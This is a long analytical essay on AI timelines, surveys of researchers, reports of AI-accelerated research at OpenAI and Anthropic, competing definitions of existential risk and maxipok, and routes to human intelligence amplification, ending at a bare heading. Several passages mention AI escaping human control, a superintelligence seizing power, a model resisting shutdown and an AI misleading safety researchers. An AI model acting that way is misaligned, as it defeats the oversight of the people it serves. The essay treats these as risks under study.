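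I. J. Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his argument establishes only that each machine could design a better one, not how long each design would take. Suppose the first machine needs twelve months to design its successor, and every further improvement takes twice as much research as the one before. If each new machine works three times as fast as the last, the next generations take eight months and then just over five, and the whole infinite series takes three years. Physical limits would stop it at some point, possibly far above human ability. If each machine works only one and a half times as fast as the last, the next generations take sixteen months and then more than twenty-one, so progress slows down even though every machine is cleverer than its predecessor.

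Logic alone can't settle this objection from diminishing returns, because it depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. The objection from bottlenecks is that research needs more than thought. Researchers have to test their ideas in large experiments, which use scarce computing power, so a thousand brilliant machines waiting for the same chips would not get results a thousand times faster. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September account of AI use inside the company, accepts part of this objection. As automation proceeds, the tasks hardest to automate take up more of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks, and computing power may also become a tighter limit.

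*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI research escapes human control, replies that cleverer researchers also get more out of the same chips. According to the wiki page *ai 2027*, about half of the growth in AI since 2020 came from better algorithms. This is a fair answer to the claim that a chip shortage would stop progress, but a less convincing one to the claim that it would slow progress, since researchers usually need to run experiments, which use chips, to discover which algorithms are better.

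AI would probably not stop at human level even if both objections were largely correct. Neither puts the limit at human ability, and a company with a machine as good as its own researchers could run many copies to continue the work. The AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 seem to have expected something like this. Their median estimate was a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty. The median respondent put the chance that the intelligence explosion argument is broadly correct at 41% to 60%.

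### What surveys found

Computer scientists have been answering questions like these for over fifty years. In the early 1970s the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 of them in Britain and America. He asked about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial. At a 2006 conference on AI's fiftieth anniversary, 41% of those who voted said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would take more than fifty years.

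Müller and Bostrom sent their questionnaire to 549 people in 2012 and 2013, and 170 replied. The median respondent gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2022, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. The most-cited authors gave it a 50% chance by 2050. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow within two years of HLMI and a 75% chance that it would follow within thirty, while the most-cited authors gave 5% and 50%. On average, respondents gave an 18% chance that the long-run result would be an existential catastrophe.

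Karnofsky used these results but didn't trust them much. He thought most respondents gave offhand answers without breaking the problem into parts, and that people who took up such questions might be unusually enthusiastic about AI. In 2016, he himself estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years.

In autumn 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed a much larger sample of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues, about 15% of those they contacted. The combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% date had been 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey, so it moved one year earlier over six years, then thirteen years earlier in about one year.

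Respondents gave full automation of labour a 50% chance by 2116, 48 years earlier than in the 2022 survey but 69 years later than for HLMI. The gap is strange, because machines that can do every task should be able to do all or nearly all occupations. Grace and colleagues do not know the reason for it. Only respondents asked about HLMI were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations had first considered specific jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have made them more cautious. They may also have allowed for the time employers take to adopt machines, despite being told not to.

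Smaller changes in wording also affected the forecasts. Respondents asked for the year by which HLMI would reach a given probability put it 17 years away, while those asked for its probability by a given year put it 34 years away. The dates therefore deserve little confidence, but the shift between surveys deserves more because the researchers asked the same questions each time and other forecasters moved in the same direction. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports that the median forecast for general AI on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, went from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025.

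### The position in late 2026

By 2026 AI companies could measure part of what the surveys had asked people to imagine. OpenAI announced in September that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

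OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), from November, estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. The share for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports the company's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, which would explain some of the improvement.

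The ideas still came mainly from people. The researchers who ran the main training stage of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, credited people with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Another researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead for long.

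The strongest evidence of a feedback loop comes from Anthropic, where four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. They attributed most of the acceleration to AI, ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and saw no significant bottleneck ahead. Staff who used the best internal model reported being about twelve times as productive. These self-reports may be inflated, but one would expect such a large gap between personal productivity and overall progress if bottlenecks slow the loop without stopping it.

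Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its researchers found most informative. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions as a way to avoid helping others go faster.

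Five days after METR published, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, changed its forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The term roughly means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

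Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028 for the superhuman researcher. Several of the methods extend the same short run of recent data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The group's forecasts have also changed considerably. 一色 reported in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* that the group's December 2025 model put largely autonomous coding in 2031 and superintelligence in 2034, partly because of limits on power and chips. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had barely changed. Three months later, METR's findings were the biggest single reason for the new dates. It is reasonable to change a forecast on strong new evidence, but the public can see only part of the evidence here.

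Some well-informed readers shifted their forecasts less. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%.

Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that forecasts based on benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in messy real work. He points out that the length of task OpenAI's agents could finish with 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than such forecasts implied. He looks mainly at OpenAI and Google, whereas METR studied Anthropic, so both could be right about the companies they studied.

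### Which definitions present systems meet

OpenAI's systems meet its own definition of a research intern. They do not seem to meet the AI Futures Project's definition of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount, which is remarkably large but well short of the whole team.

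No present system is an AGI in the sense of handling any intellectual task, because the best models still fail at some things that most people find easy. No system meets Grace and colleagues' definition of HLMI or automates all labour either, since both include physical work. Müller and Bostrom's older definition is harder to apply because it depends on what a "typical human" is, and one of their respondents objected that he or she could not say. A leading model may well do better at most desk professions than a typical person with no training in them, but matching a typical lawyer or engineer is a much harder test. Current models cannot do manual professions by either standard.

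Present systems are not superintelligent either, because they do not greatly exceed people in virtually all domains, even if they are far ahead in some. It is less certain whether they are transformative. They don't yet do all the work of human scientists unaided, and no transition on the scale of the industrial revolution has taken place. But Open Philanthropy pointed out that the effects of the industrial revolution may have been practically guaranteed by 1810, before most of them had happened, and that someone living then would have had trouble telling.

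## Existential risk as lost posthuman potential

Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI covers a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution, whether it turns out well or badly. AI-risk writers use the term "existential risk" for the risk of an outcome so bad that humanity could never recover. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether those people could recover. He classed car theft as personal and endurable, genocide as local and terminal, and existential risks as global and terminal. The bad outcome of an existential risk "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

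People with no interest in transhumanism could accept that definition, because it leaves open what the potential is for. Bostrom specified this when he classified existential risks.

### The four classes of 2002

Bostrom took the words "bang" and "whimper" from T.S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men". The classes are:

- Bangs: intelligent life from Earth goes extinct fairly suddenly, through an accident or deliberate destruction.
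- Crunches: human life continues, but humanity permanently loses the chance to develop into posthumanity.
- Shrieks: some form of posthumanity arises, but it is only a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable.
- Whimpers: a posthuman civilisation arises, then gradually and irrevocably loses almost everything we value.

The posthumans Bostrom had in mind were beings "that we might one day be able to become". Of his four classes of existential risk, bangs are the only one he could have described without referring to posthumans. In the other three, humanity never reaches posthumanity, reaches only a narrow form of it, or reaches it and then sees it spoiled.

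His bangs include nuclear war, engineered viruses and a badly programmed superintelligence. In one of his shrieks, an uploaded person becomes superhumanly intelligent before anyone else, stops others from uploading and remakes the world to suit itself. In his main example of a whimper, competition slowly eliminates everyone who spends time on unproductive activities such as play. The crunches include a world government, run by a religious or ecological movement, that uses advanced surveillance to stop technological progress permanently. He compares this scenario to Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*.

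Bostrom also lists a kind of crunch that needs no tyrant, "technological arrest", in which becoming posthuman proves too difficult. If people abolished war and poverty and lived contentedly for as long as the planet allowed, but never extended their lives or minds much beyond the present range, they would have suffered an existential disaster under his classification. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* raises the question of whether an existential catastrophe has to look catastrophic. This one would not look catastrophic, and the people living through it might never notice it.

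Bostrom accepted this consequence and used it to argue that we should not blame technology for existential risks, because without technology we would have no chance of avoiding an existential disaster. That is true, but only because he had already defined the failure to develop technology as a disaster.

Bostrom thought crunches much less likely than bangs and said they should not dominate anyone's thinking for now. In a later paper, he explained that a permanent halt was improbable because it would have to bind every country and every underground movement for tens of thousands of years. The surveillance or mind control needed to enforce it might also change human life so much that the result would count as posthuman anyway.

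Some transhumanists disliked the concept for the opposite reason, that it was too timid. An essay published by IEET, the think tank Bostrom had co-founded, called it "rather un-transhumanist in spirit" because he treated risk as a threat.

### Technological maturity and long-term potential

In 2013 Bostrom redefined an existential risk as one that threatens either to end intelligent life from Earth prematurely or to drastically and permanently destroy its potential for "desirable future development". He also replaced the four classes of risk. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) describes the new classes, which all refer to "technological maturity", the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. Humanity might die out before reaching maturity, collapse or stagnate and never reach it, reach it in an irredeemably flawed way, or reach it and then come to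 ruin.

Replacing posthumanity with technological maturity shifted the focus from what people are to what a civilisation can do. In principle, a society of unmodified people with superb machines could reach maturity. Readers can also interpret "desirable" according to their own values, though Bostrom had already used the word in 2002 to define shrieks, and had admitted that nobody could identify a shriek without knowing what was desirable.

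The contented society that never gets much beyond present technology still fails the new test. Bostrom also wrote that permanently ruling out a transformation of human biology "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe". This is weaker than the 2002 version, in which missing posthumanity was a disaster by definition, but he had clearly not abandoned the idea. He was also not attached to the human species as such. According to Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*, he used "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life. He thought it need not be a catastrophe if people altered themselves so much that they could no longer interbreed with us.

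The philosopher Toby Ord went further in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, without mentioning posthumanity or technological maturity. As Cremer and Kemp describe his view, this potential is the whole set of futures open to us. Ord thinks humanity should first reduce the risks to a low level and then hold a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion of what to do with that potential.

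Ord's explanations keep much of the older picture. Convergence Analysis quotes him saying that if we give rise to new kinds of moral agents, "humanity" should include them. In *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves*, he calls humanity a seed that could "grow into something even more amazing". A reader can accept his definition without sharing that hope, which was much harder with the classes of 2002.

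Other philosophers have dropped potential from the definition. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers whether to define existential catastrophe as a loss of potential or as a loss of expected value, which is the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. The two can differ. If a society kept every option open but was almost certain to choose badly, its potential would be intact but the expected value of its future would be low.

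### Four futures under three definitions

These definitions agree about some futures and give strikingly different answers about others. In the table, "catastrophe" means an existential one.

| Future | Bostrom, 2002 | Bostrom, 2013 | Ord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies and nothing intelligent replaces them | Catastrophe (a bang) | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| People flourish under a permanent ban on enhancement | Catastrophe (a crunch) | Possibly, even if other technology reaches maturity | Only if enhancement is a large part of our potential |
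| Benevolent machines look after people, who stay unchanged | Catastrophe if the machines rule out change for ever | Only if the result is irredeemably flawed | Only if people have lost most of the futures worth having |
| Machines survive and people do not | Only if the machines' world is narrow or loses what we value | Only if the machines' future is undesirable | Not if the machines are moral agents with good futures open to them |

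The ban counts as an existential risk under any of the three definitions only if it is permanent. If a later generation could repeal it, people would still have the potential to become posthuman, even after a thousand years without enhancement.

In a footnote on crunches, Bostrom considered a benevolent but badly programmed superintelligence that held humanity back indefinitely. He thought this would be a shriek unless the machine was too limited to count as a form of posthumanity itself, in which case it could be a "whimper" (he seems to have meant a crunch). This condition shows that it was unclear from the start whether posthumanity meant improved people or any superhuman mind.

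The later definitions also allow for an existential catastrophe in which people stay alive and comfortable. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, counts it as an existential catastrophe if a superintelligence takes control, creates a future of almost no value and conserves humans much as we have conserved giant pandas. A superintelligence might instead leave people richer, freer and able to change their minds about enhancement, in which case it is hard to see what they would have permanently lost.

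The last row is the most surprising because if a machine kills everyone and keeps running, Earth-originating intelligent life has not literally gone extinct. The machine is intelligent and came from Earth. In 2002, Bostrom listed badly programmed superintelligence as both a bang and a shriek. Under the 2013 wording, the paperclip factory counts as a catastrophe because a universe of paperclips is a poor use of the future, and the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* is not enough by itself.

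Bostrom's 2002 classes make a happy world with a permanent ban on enhancement a disaster by definition, while a world in which every human being has died might not count as one. Most people would find that backwards. Bostrom could reply that killing billions of people is an atrocity whatever we call the result, and he does distinguish a species that transforms itself into something new from one that dies out with no meaningful continuation. But a machine that engineers built from scratch does not clearly fit either case.

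### Maxipok

Bostrom's classification matters more because he attached a rule to it, which he called maxipok: maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. He offered it as a rule of thumb for people acting out of concern for humanity as a whole, and accepted that there are other moral aims. He distinguished it from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Since we can never rule out extinction completely, following maximin would mean assuming that extinction is coming and enjoying ourselves while we can.

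Maxipok treats all okay outcomes alike, even if some are much better than others. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of terrorists with advanced bioweapons who have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. Maxipok would favour a strong world government that reduced this risk to zero, even if it also locked in more authoritarian control and made the future 5% worse for ever.

The paper splits the effect of any action into two parts. Let P be the chance of avoiding catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if we do avoid it. Write P₀ and K₀ for the values if we do nothing, and P₁ and K₁ for the values if we act. Counting a catastrophe as worth nothing, the gain from acting is:

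(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

The left-hand part is what we gain by making catastrophe less likely, and the right-hand part is what we gain or lose in the futures where we survive. If a good future is worth 100, the world government gains 1 (0.01 × 100) from the lower risk and loses 5 from the worse future, for a net loss of 4. Maxipok leaves out the loss of 5, which is larger than the gain.

The rule would still work if nearly all likely futures were either excellent or close to worthless, because then there would be little to gain by improving a future that was already okay. Bostrom said that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures divide this sharply. *Beyond Existential Risk* disputes that they do. For example, several groups might share the resources of space, and some might use their share far better than others, so the total value could fall anywhere between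 the two extremes.

One argument for a sharp division implies that a crunch need not be a drastic loss. The paper describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any one time, all wonderfully happy, free and at peace, on a restored Earth. Most of us would not accept a 99.9% risk of painless extinction for a 0.1% chance of something better still. If that intuition is right, such a world already has a good part of the value of the best possible future. Nothing in the description requires its people to be posthuman, so a permanently human future could have that much value too.

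*Beyond Existential Risk* does not endorse the ceiling on value that would support the intuition. Such a ceiling would make the best action today depend on how well life had gone in ancient societies or on distant planets, which seems absurd. But the paper does make clear that calling a crunch a disaster depends on a view about how much better any life could be than a good human life.

A comment on the essay *Against Maxipok* argues that maxipok can be a valuable heuristic even if the strong form of the rule is false. The heuristic version is closer to what Bostrom first proposed.

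### Cremer and Kemp's objection

Cremer and Kemp argue that the study of existential risk grew out of what they call the techno-utopian approach, and that the field's central definitions still depend on it. They identify three beliefs behind the approach. The first is transhumanism, with its hope of posthuman lives far better than ours. The second is total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize total well-being, so every additional happy life counts. The third is strong longtermism, the view that our most important decisions matter mainly through their effects on the far future. They concede that not everyone who uses the approach holds all three.

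Cremer and Kemp first object that few people share this outlook. In a survey of philosophers, only 23.6% favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In 2007, 90% of the 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association who answered a survey were men. The membership figure does not show who agrees with transhumanism, and Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows how many people would accept its premises if asked.

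Their best example is a world in which people live sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress. They say the techno-utopian approach puts this in the same category as an early nuclear extinction and treats the two as morally equivalent. This overstates the case a little, because two disasters can share a label without being equally bad. But the complaint holds against maxipok, since neither outcome is "okay" and the rule therefore gives no reason to prefer the gentler one.

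Cremer and Kemp do not think Ord's more neutral wording solves the problem. He wants humanity to make itself safe first and work out what its potential is afterwards, but nobody can list the threats to something before knowing what it is. Ord also counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe, though someone who cared mainly about virtue or equality might not. Cremer and Kemp prefer Bostrom's openly transhumanist version in one respect, because readers can see the values in it and reject them.

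The objection has practical consequences. Ord judged AI to be the largest source of existential risk over the next century, yet Cremer and Kemp say his book *The Precipice* recommended research on aligned general AI rather than delaying or stopping AI development. They suspect that the techno-utopian approach makes abandoning a powerful technology look either impossible or disastrous.

This is plausible, but people with no wish to become posthuman could give the same advice because they believe bans cannot work. Cremer and Kemp answer that some bans do work. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon as a weapon during the Vietnam War, and a 1976 treaty against such methods seems to have curtailed further research. Longtermists do not always favour pressing ahead, either. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests international agreements and limits on computing power as possible ways to postpone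 general AI.

Cremer and Kemp propose separating the science from the ethics, so that researchers could study what might kill everyone or cause a global catastrophe without first deciding which distant future would be best.

### How far agreement about extinction goes

AI-safety researchers can reply that they already work on preventing extinction, which is bad on almost any ethical view. Cremer and Kemp largely agree. They cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and psychological trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent future people from being born.

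The Center for AI Safety's 2023 public statement used the narrower idea, calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A discussion of the book *More Everything Forever* lists Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Ord and the futurist Ray Kurzweil among the signers. The philosopher Peter Singer also signed, although Cremer and Kemp cite him as a critic who warned that people could use existential risk to justify almost anything. His signature was consistent with that warning because the statement did not mention a posthuman future.

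This reply justifies much safety work. An engineer who tests whether a model would resist being switched off, or tries to make it follow its users' intentions, doesn't need an opinion about uploading. Someone who expected people never to change would have the same reasons to want that work to succeed.

Concern for people alive today does not explain why preventing extinction should take priority over preventing every other disaster. Suppose one programme would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, and another would cut the risk of a plague that kills half of humanity by two points. With eight billion people alive, the first would save eight million lives on average and the second eighty million. Someone who counts only present lives should therefore fund the second. *Book Review*, on Ord's book, says his argument implies that we should take these risks even more seriously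 than our wish not to die would require.

The extra weight given to extinction comes from future people, who could all be ordinary humans rather than posthumans. Cremer and Kemp mention a low estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives if humanity never leaves Earth, more than a million times the present population. The argument for putting extinction first therefore needs a form of longtermism but not transhumanism.

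Agreement about extinction also doesn't cover disasters that people survive. Someone who valued freedom and self-government could object to living like a conserved panda without wanting enhancement. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter on Bostrom's concept, draws on Hannah Arendt, who described concentration camps as laboratories for changing human nature. She feared that a regime could remove people from political life altogether. That would be a terrible loss even if posthumanity were impossible.

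The posthuman premise matters most when people decide how much danger to accept for the sake of advanced technology. If the choice were between a permanent ban that keeps everyone safe but human and a project with a 90% chance of killing everyone and a 10% chance of a splendid posthuman future, applying maxipok and the 2002 classes literally would mean choosing the project, because the ban has no chance of an okay outcome. Someone who cared only about preventing extinction would choose the ban. Bostrom never recommended taking such a gamble, and maxipok is a rule of thumb that can fail in extreme cases.

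A temporary pause may not resolve the disagreement, because although it leaves humanity's potential intact, it could become permanent. As an invented example, suppose that building superhuman AI now has a 10% chance of causing extinction. A fifty-year pause would lower that to 6%, but with a 5% chance of becoming a permanent ban on everything that could make people posthuman. For anyone concerned only with extinction, the pause is clearly better. On the 2002 classification, such a ban would also be an existential catastrophe, so the pause lowers the chance of an okay outcome from 90% to about 89%, and maxipok narrowly favours going ahead.

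## Making people smarter before machines surpass them

A long pause in AI development would leave time to raise human intelligence, which transhumanists wanted to do anyway. People would then bring about the posthuman transition by changing themselves, and superhuman machines would come later, if at all. Vernor Vinge had already discussed this route in his 1993 essay on the singularity.

In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) listed four ways technology might produce greater-than-human intelligence. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent by themselves, or a large network might do so together with its users. The link between a person and a computer might become so close that the user could be considered superhumanly intelligent. Biologists might find ways to improve the brain. Vinge contrasted artificial intelligence with "Intelligence Amplification", his term for work on networks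 and interfaces that adds to what people can do. Later writers also use the term for drugs and genetic changes.

He thought amplifying human intelligence was very likely easier than building an AI, because it starts with a mind that already works instead of requiring someone to work out what a mind is and then construct one. He also thought amplification was already well under way, largely unnoticed, since every better way of finding or sharing information adds a little to human intelligence.

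### Genes

In the simplest kind of genetic enhancement, a clinic creates several embryos by in vitro fertilisation and reads the DNA of each. A score that adds up many small genetic effects predicts which embryo would grow into the most intelligent adult, and the parents choose that one. Some fertility companies already sell such scores.

The likely gains from embryo selection are modest. Suppose the genetic differences between siblings have a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points. With a perfect genetic score, the best of ten embryos would on average be about 11.5 points above the group's mean, and the best of a hundred about 19 points above it. Real scores are far from perfect. If a score correlates at 0.4 with the true differences, choosing from ten embryos gains less than five points on average.

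People who see enhancement as an answer to AI want much more than that. *HIA and X-risk part 2*, an essay on how human intelligence amplification might increase the danger from AI, describes a large gain as 30 or 50 IQ points, enough to take someone from average to genius. One way to get there is repeated embryo selection, which Bostrom and Carl Shulman discussed in a 2014 paper. Scientists would turn cells from the best embryos into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos and select again, for several generations, before anyone had a baby. Another way is to edit many genes in a single embryo, which is far beyond anything scientists have tried in people. The researcher who produced the first babies from edited embryos, in China in 2018, was trying to protect them from HIV by disabling one gene, and he went to prison for it.

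Evolution also gives a general reason to doubt that large gains in intelligence are easy. If it could have made a change to the human brain and did not, the change probably would have harmed survival or reproduction. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (Benson-Tilsen, 2024) calls this Algernon's law and suggests several ways around it. Embryo selection could be much stronger than natural selection was, and recent evolution may have favoured traits other than intelligence. Some of the old drawbacks may also have gone. For example, a brain that used more energy would have been a burden when food was scarce, but would hardly matter to someone with plenty to eat.

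### Brain implants and the merge

Vinge also discussed direct links between brains and computers. He thought even a link carrying 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke victims. A connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but engineers would have to place a huge web of electrodes very precisely.

The best-known company in the field is Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016. Its first patient, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, received his implant in January 2024. In *The Merge*, Vance describes how a surgeon removed a disc of skull and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into the motor cortex, the brain area that controls movement. The electrodes pick up signals from nearby neurons, and software turns them into cursor movements. According to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, users start by trying to move a hand, and within minutes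 they stop thinking about the hand and just move the cursor.

Engineers measure the speed of such control in bits per second. Picking one of 1,024 equally likely targets every second is a rate of ten bits per second. Neuralink announced a record of 11.32 in October 2026, in a post that ETV Bharat reproduced. An able-bodied person with a mouse averages 8 to 10. Neuralink's rate is wonderful for someone who cannot move, but it is about a ninth of what Vinge had in mind for stroke patients. It lets the user control a computer about as well as a person with a mouse does, but it doesn't make the user smarter.

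The technology is also still experimental. In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration allowed Neuralink to begin its first pivotal trial, the kind of study a company needs before it can ask to sell a device. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, reports that people with the paralysing disease ALS may be eligible, and that more than 30 people have taken part in the company's work.

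Musk's larger hope is that people and AI will become one, which Silicon Valley calls "the merge". Sam Altman, who had co-founded OpenAI two years earlier, argued in his 2017 essay *The Merge* that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be. He therefore thought a merge was "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, humanity might turn out to be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software. The Nation (2026) cites the essay as evidence that Altman did not expect humanity to exist in its present form for long.

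Altman was vague about what merging involves. He wrote that it might mean electrodes in the brain, or that "we could all just become really close friends with a chatbot". He believed merging had already begun, because phones tell us what to do and search engines decide what we think. These are odd examples of amplification, because they describe software influencing people without making them smarter. In a footnote he complained that the same technology had ruined his attention span and made him angrier.

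In January 2026 Altman and others launched Merge Labs, with $252 million from investors including OpenAI. Observer's *Sam Altman's Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk's Neuralink* (2026) says the company hopes to avoid putting implants into brain tissue by using molecules to connect with neurons and ultrasound to carry the information, and is thinking "in decades rather than years". OpenAI, meanwhile, wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so Altman seems to expect such AI well before people can merge with it. The futurist Ray Kurzweil expected the same order. According to Fortune (2026), he predicted in 2005 that human-level AI would arrive around 2029 and that humans and computers would merge around 2045, so machines would keep improving for about sixteen years before people joined them.

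Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think people could never keep up with AI this way. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare the plan to building cyborg horses in 1908 to compete with the Model T. A cyborg horse as fast as a racing car may be possible, but nobody would build one before building racing cars. They add that screens already deliver information to the brain quite well. To beat reading, an implant would have to fit new knowledge into a person's existing beliefs and skills, and scientists don't know how the brain stores any of these.

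Keeping pace would not be enough. Altman's argument is about conflict, and an implant does not remove a conflict with a machine that has its own goals. A hostile AI would still be a threat to a person with a fast connection to it, and it might now be able to send signals into her brain. Merging would prevent the conflict only if the machine came to share the person's goals, and getting it to do so is the alignment problem.

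### Uploading people first

Another proposal is to upload people before anyone builds a superhuman AI from scratch. A hundred uploaded copies of a trusted researcher, each running ten times faster than a person, would do a thousand years of research in one year. If the copying worked, they would have her conscience as well as her expertise.

In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom published the standard plan for scanning and emulating a brain, *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*. The approach appeals to engineers because they wouldn't have to understand intelligence, only how each kind of part in the brain behaves and how the parts connect, just as someone could copy a watch without knowing why it keeps time.

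By 2025 scientists had mapped the complete wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain and used it to build a simulation. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) think faithful emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as flies and bees, could come within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars at most. But a mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, and a human about a million times as many.

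The largest brain simulations are not uploads, though they are easy to mistake for them. Dueweke (2025) reported that researchers had used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a whole mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion connections. No one has mapped the full wiring of a mouse's brain, so the simulation can't be a copy of any particular mouse, and it has no mouse's memories. It could still help to show how epilepsy spreads through a cortex.

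Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that imaging all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200 million to $300 million. Paying people to correct the computer's tracing of the connections would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) estimates that mapping one neuron cost about $16,000 in 1986 and that the cost will approach $1 by 2030. At $1 each, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost about $86 billion, which a rich government could afford.

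A wiring map is not enough, because it does not show how strongly the neurons affect each other or how they behave over time. For that, scientists need recordings of living brains, and no one has yet recorded every neuron in any animal's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore consider data, not computing power, the main bottleneck. In their preface, they estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

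More money and staff might speed up brain emulation, but that could backfire. To emulate a brain, scientists have to learn how it stores and processes information, and AI developers could use those discoveries long before anyone could upload a person. Yudkowsky and Soares ask in a footnote whether half-understood findings about the brain would inspire AI researchers before the biologists could finish. Bostrom made a similar point earlier in *Superintelligence*. AI built this way would borrow some of the brain's methods without containing anyone's values, the outcome an uploads-first strategy is supposed to avoid. Even a successful upload might improve itself and seize power.

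### Working with AI tools

In the fourth version, people work closely with AI systems, without surgery, and get more or better work done than either could alone. Vinge wrote in 1993 that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any existing written intelligence test. He suggested letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, and he wanted software that people could guide while it worked, not just consult like an oracle.

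AI tools are the only way of making people smarter that already makes a large difference to intellectual work, as in OpenAI's use of research agents. A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's overview asked why its methods didn't include such tools, since ChatGPT already let him write more complicated programs than he could alone.

But the partnership may not last. *We have to Upgrade* refers to an idea called "cyborg periods". In each field, people are at first better than AI, then people with AI are better than AI alone, and finally AI alone is best. Chess has gone through all three stages. For some years a strong player with a computer could beat the computer, but a human partner now adds little or nothing. AI research seems to be in the middle stage, and if the forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher are right, it won't be there for long.

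Some writers conclude that people will need a closer connection to machines. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that it is hard to see how humanity will keep its "collective grasp on the world" without an accelerated fusion of people and machines. But the human half would still be slower. Fusion also relies on the systems that people are worried about. A researcher who uses an AI to check whether AI is safe may reach the wrong answer faster if the AI misleads her.

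### An enhanced person starts with human values

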